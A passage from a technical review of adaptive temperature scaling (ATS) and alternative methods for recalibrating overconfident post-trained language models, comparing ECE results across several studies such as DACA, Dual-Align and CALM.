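Xie and colleagues present ATS as a remedy for calibration lost in RLHF, and their results show that it reduced overconfidence in chat models. But they didn't measure any model before post-training, even though Meta had published the base versions of both Llama models. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much calibration these models had lost on these benchmarks, whether ATS restored any of it, or whether an ECE of 0.125 on MMLU is close to what Llama-2-7b had before post-training.

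Xie and colleagues don't describe their prompts, so part of the overconfidence they measured could come from how they asked the questions. The comparison in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) would help test this. It covers three variants of each model on MMLU: the base model, the instruction-tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the instruction-tuned model with its chat format. Using the same prompt for the first two separates the effect of training from the effect of the format. The instruction-tuned models were more accurate but less well calibrated than the base models.

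### Accuracy, helpfulness and noise

Xie and colleagues also write that ATS does not impede the performance gains from RLHF. The accuracy figures support this only trivially, because ATS could not change the top-ranked letter on MMLU or the free answers, which came from the original model. The researchers collected no ratings of helpfulness or preference, the qualities RLHF is meant to improve. Such ratings would matter only if a developer sampled new text from the rescaled probabilities, which Xie and colleagues didn't try.

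The original experiments give one figure for each setting, with no error bars. This hardly matters for the large differences. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions and TruthfulQA has 817, so chance variation in which questions a benchmark includes would move a model's accuracy by only about 0.004 and 0.016 respectively, far less than the gains on those benchmarks. But the differences of 0.002 and 0.004 in ECE on TriviaQA are too small to rank the methods. Retraining the three heads from a different random start could also change their ranking.

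The head performed well on benchmarks unrelated to its training data, so Xie and colleagues suggested that it captures general principles of predictive uncertainty. But every model started with an ECE of at least 0.14 on every benchmark. When models are this overconfident, a head that lowered confidence everywhere would also appear to transfer well. A stricter test would include a task on which the original model was already well calibrated, to see whether the head leaves its confidence unchanged.

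Xie and colleagues also note that they did not test how ATS interacts with confidence measures for whole answers, such as semantic uncertainty, which avoid averaging over the wording of a single response.

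## What have later studies found about ATS and its alternatives?

### ATS against a single temperature

Lamb and colleagues tested ATS on semantic confidence. They compared it with a single temperature and with diagonal Platt scaling, the vector scaling that Xie and colleagues had tried. They used three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Ministral-8B. The models answered short factual questions from memory (TriviaQA and Natural Questions) or with a passage containing the answer (SQuAD).

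For each question, they drew ten responses from the rescaled model, grouped them by meaning and computed semantic confidence in seven ways. The simplest measure, E-SC, is the share of responses in the largest group, which Nakkiran and colleagues also used. The table gives the calibration error of E-SC, using a version of ECE with equal numbers of answers in each bin. The two fixed temperatures come from earlier work on semantic uncertainty, and the column labels are Lamb and colleagues' own.

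| Model | Dataset | Fixed, labelled 1.0 | Fixed, labelled 0.5 | Platt | ATS | Single fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.168 | 0.149 | 0.057 |
| | SQuAD | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| Qwen | TriviaQA | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.170 | 0.204 | 0.080 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.314 | 0.315 | 0.155 |
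| | SQuAD | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.058 |
| Ministral | TriviaQA | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.109 | 0.152 | 0.064 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.055 |
| | SQuAD | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.090 | 0.112 | 0.104 |

When the models answered from memory, ATS left about two to three times as much error as the single temperature. But the single temperature was not better on all seven measures. For Llama on TriviaQA, ATS had a slightly better Brier score (0.143 against 0.150) on a measure that combines group size with token probabilities.

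The two fixed-temperature columns look swapped. These models are overconfident when they answer from memory, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 should raise the error, but in the table the error falls sharply. Ministral's fitted temperature on TriviaQA was 1.00 for five of the seven measures, so the errors for those five should match the column labelled 1, but four of them match the column labelled 0.5 to within 0.001.

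If the labels are right, ATS improved calibration over the unscaled model in all six closed-book rows, but by less than a single temperature did. If they are swapped, the unscaled model is the one labelled 0.5, and ATS made calibration worse in seven of the nine rows.

On SQuAD, the models answered about 95% of questions correctly and were already well calibrated, and the single temperature did not reduce calibration error. But for Qwen it raised AUROC to 0.726, from 0.534 and 0.618 at the two fixed temperatures. Ties in confidence may explain the increase. At a low temperature, all ten responses often agree, so right and wrong answers both get a confidence of 1. A higher temperature breaks some of these ties, probably more often when the model is unsure.

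### Does a single temperature gain from the ATS loss?

The original experiments didn't test a single temperature trained with selective smoothing. Lamb and colleagues tried every method with both cross-entropy and selective smoothing. For each confidence measure, they kept the setting with the best Brier score on 2,000 validation questions. They plotted the results for the two losses but didn't tabulate them.

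The fitted temperatures still give some evidence of which loss was selected. For a given model and dataset, cross-entropy produces one temperature, and selective smoothing produces one for each of the four values of $\alpha$ tested. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the selected temperatures were 1.32, 1.56, 1.80 and 2.07, depending on the confidence measure, so at least three of them must come from selective smoothing.

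A single temperature seems to benefit from the ATS loss, though the temperatures don't show by how much. The 2025 workshop version of the study, *Semantic Calibration of LLMs Through the Lens of Temperature Scaling*, attributed more of the improvement to the loss. It reported that a single temperature can improve semantic calibration when paired with a suitable loss, such as selective logit smoothing. This fits the original MMLU results, where changing the loss accounted for about 70% of the gain.

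### Why this is not a replication

Lamb and colleagues' results don't contradict the original scores, because the two tests measured different things. Xie and colleagues averaged token probabilities over one response from the original model. Lamb and colleagues measured agreement between responses from the rescaled model, so the temperature also changed which answers the model gave.

The training data also favoured the single temperature, which works best when it is fitted on data from the same dataset as the test questions. Lamb and colleagues fitted every method this way, on about 60,000 questions. Their experiment therefore did not test what Xie and colleagues saw as a main advantage of ATS, that it needs no data from the task.

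Lamb and colleagues also used different learning rates, training the ATS head at 0.00001, a fifth of the original starting rate, and the single temperature at 0.0001. They tried only one rate for each, so the head might have done better at another rate.

### Did the head overfit to filler words?

Lamb and colleagues think ATS fit filler words too closely, because these words are so common and the ATS head has millions of parameters. A single temperature can't do this because it has to suit the whole text. They report that ATS often reached a training loss near zero, while the single temperature had a higher training loss but better semantic confidence.

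That evidence is indirect, because they don't report the loss on new text. Overfitting would show up as a low loss on the training text and a much higher one on new text. If the head also predicted filler well on new text, the problem would be that a token-level loss is a poor guide to confidence in meanings, rather than overfitting. They also describe question-answering calibration sets as relatively small, but theirs had about 60,000 examples each.

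The near-zero loss is hard to explain. If the model's top token is wrong, no temperature can make the right token more probable than the top one, so the right token's probability is at most one half. Cross-entropy on that token is therefore at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose answers are four tokens long and the model gets 60% of them wrong, roughly the error rate on Natural Questions. Each wrong answer has at least one wrong top token, so the top token is wrong for at least 15% of all tokens, and the average loss can't fall below about 0.10. Selective smoothing has a higher minimum, because the loss on each wrong top token is at least $\alpha \log |V|$.

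A loss close to zero would therefore mean that the model already predicted nearly all of the averaged tokens correctly. A more direct test would be to record the head's temperatures on new questions, separately for filler and answer words.

Liu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding*, used temperatures to bring a small model's token probabilities closer to those of the large model it drafts text for. They also found that learned heads fell short. For one pair of models, using the large model's probabilities to choose the best temperature for every token would have raised the estimated number of tokens accepted per round from 3.07 to 4.06. A learned head reached only 3.52, compared with 3.51 for one temperature per task.

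### Borrowing confidence from a base model

Other ways to correct overconfidence differ mainly in whether they require labelled questions, access to a base model, or the means to retrain the chat model. The studies that introduced the next four methods did not compare them with ATS, so they provide only indirect evidence about it, from their results for scaling with a single temperature.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fit a single temperature without labels. Their method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), gives the same multiple-choice questions to a chat model and a base model, then chooses the temperature that brings the chat model's option probabilities closest to the base model's.

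DACA only uses questions on which the two models choose the same option. Suppose the base model ranks B first and gives C a probability of 0.2, while the chat model chooses C. The 0.2 doesn't account for post-training, which may have made the chat model more likely to be right. Matching the base model would then make the chat model underconfident. Luo and colleagues argue that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the chat model's choice less than an equal share of the probability. Their claim always holds with two options but can fail with four. For example, a finite temperature can fit better if both models give almost no probability to the same two options.

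DACA cut Gemma-3-12B-Instruct's average ECE across MMLU's 57 subjects from 23.7% to 8.6%. A temperature fitted with labels did worse, at 9.7%, probably because each subject had few labelled validation questions. DACA also works with an unrelated base model. With Gemma-3-12B as the reference, it cut GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 21.2% to 7.0%. DACA had no access to GPT-4o's base model, so it can't have been recovering GPT-4o's own earlier confidence.

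The same study measured one Llama-3.1-8B model after successive stages of post-training. ECE on the medical questions was 14.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 25.1% after DPO, and 25.2% after a further stage of reinforcement learning. This agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B.

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dual-Align, which also uses the questions that DACA discards. Dual-Align reads a provisional answer from each layer of both models and finds the layer where the models diverge most sharply. It then measures how evenly the chat model's support for its answer is spread from that layer on, and favours a temperature that makes this spread similar to the base model's. For each question, it weighs this goal against matching the final probabilities, according to how sharply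 the models diverge. It still produces one temperature for all questions.

| Model (ECE on MMLU, %) | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.7 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.8 | 16.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

It is less clear whether finding the right layer for each question helps. For the Llama model, always starting three-quarters of the way through the network gave an ECE of 2.8%. The full method gave 2.9% in the main results but 2.4% in the comparison of layers, so any benefit is no larger than the difference between those two figures.

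All three corrections in the table use a single temperature and differ only in its value. A well-chosen temperature leaves little calibration error on multiple-choice questions with lettered answers, much as Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022. But the single temperature used in the ATS experiments barely improved the calibration of Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU.

### Retraining the chat model

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a model that reflected their preferences would favour it by 70 to 30. RLHF and DPO tend to push the model further towards the preferred response. Xiao and colleagues argue that the same effect makes models put too much probability on one option in multiple-choice questions, whether or not it is right. The overconfidence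 they observe fits this account but doesn't rule out other causes.

Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the chat model on about 3,000 labelled exam questions. The main version is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the letter of the correct answer. They also designed an explicit penalty for calibration error, but found that it made little difference in this version and report results without it.

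On new questions from the same datasets, retraining cut the ECE of a DPO-trained Llama-3.1-8B from 0.195 to 0.024, compared with 0.113 for a single temperature. Retraining also gave a lower ECE than a single temperature on the other three models. But the single temperature did better on every model when calibration was measured over all four options instead of just the chosen one. The study also checked response quality, which the ATS experiments had not done. GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's responses to the original's between 46% and 62% of the time, depending on the model.

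Jin, Wang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, retested calibration-aware fine-tuning alongside a new method called CALM in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026). CALM also retrains the model, but with adjustable scales and shifts on the logits. One part of the training fits the model to the correct answers, and the other sets the scales and shifts to make predictions on held-out questions as spread out as possible. This counteracts overconfidence without using those questions' labels.

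Each method was trained either on exam questions like those in the test or on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The table gives the ECE on the test questions.

| Training data | Method | Llama-3.1 | Vicuna-7B | OLMo-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Single temperature | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 0.241 | 0.239 | 0.237 | 0.245 |
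| | CALM | 0.175 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.253 |
| Alpaca | Single temperature | 0.251 | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.274 |
| | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 0.171 | 0.175 | 0.181 | 0.204 |
| | CALM | 0.105 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.082 |
| None | Uncorrected model | 0.178 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.335 |

When fitted on exam questions, the single temperature beat both retraining methods on all four models, reversing the earlier ranking. For the Llama model, calibration-aware fine-tuning gave an ECE of 0.024 in the first study and 0.241 in the second, while a single temperature gave 0.113 in the first and 0.022 in the second. The studies used somewhat different questions and training settings, so the advantage of calibration-aware fine-tuning seems to depend heavily on such details.

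With Alpaca, CALM did best on three of the four models, and the single temperature left Llama and Vicuna worse calibrated than before. But CALM also lowered Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6% and Llama's average score on five general benchmarks by 5.8 points. Results for Mistral and Llama varied noticeably between training runs.

The Alpaca test closely resembles the original ATS experiments on MMLU. It supports the suspicion that Xie and colleagues' single temperature did badly because of the text they fitted it to. ATS would also be most useful in this setting, because a developer without labelled exam questions can't rely on a single temperature. Adding ATS to the comparison would show whether it transfers better than CALM. ATS would not change the model's accuracy on lettered questions.

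### Deciding which answers to keep

Some users need confidence only to decide which answers to accept. In the DACA study, Luo and colleagues discarded answers to medical questions when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. At every threshold they tried, the remaining answers were more accurate after recalibration than before. But recalibration lowered the model's confidence, so fewer answers passed each threshold. Accuracy among the accepted answers could therefore rise even if the recalibrated confidences were no better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

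Lamb and colleagues made a fairer comparison for Qwen by discarding the same share of answers before and after recalibration. Using a single temperature helped on SQuAD even when they discarded few answers, but on TriviaQA it helped mainly when they discarded many.

Such gains are impossible with some measures of confidence. For open-ended questions, Luo and colleagues had the model judge whether its answer was right and used the probability of "yes" as its confidence. On TruthfulQA, DACA cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 31.0% to 5.2%. But when the only options are "yes" and "no", a single temperature doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so the AUROC could not have improved.
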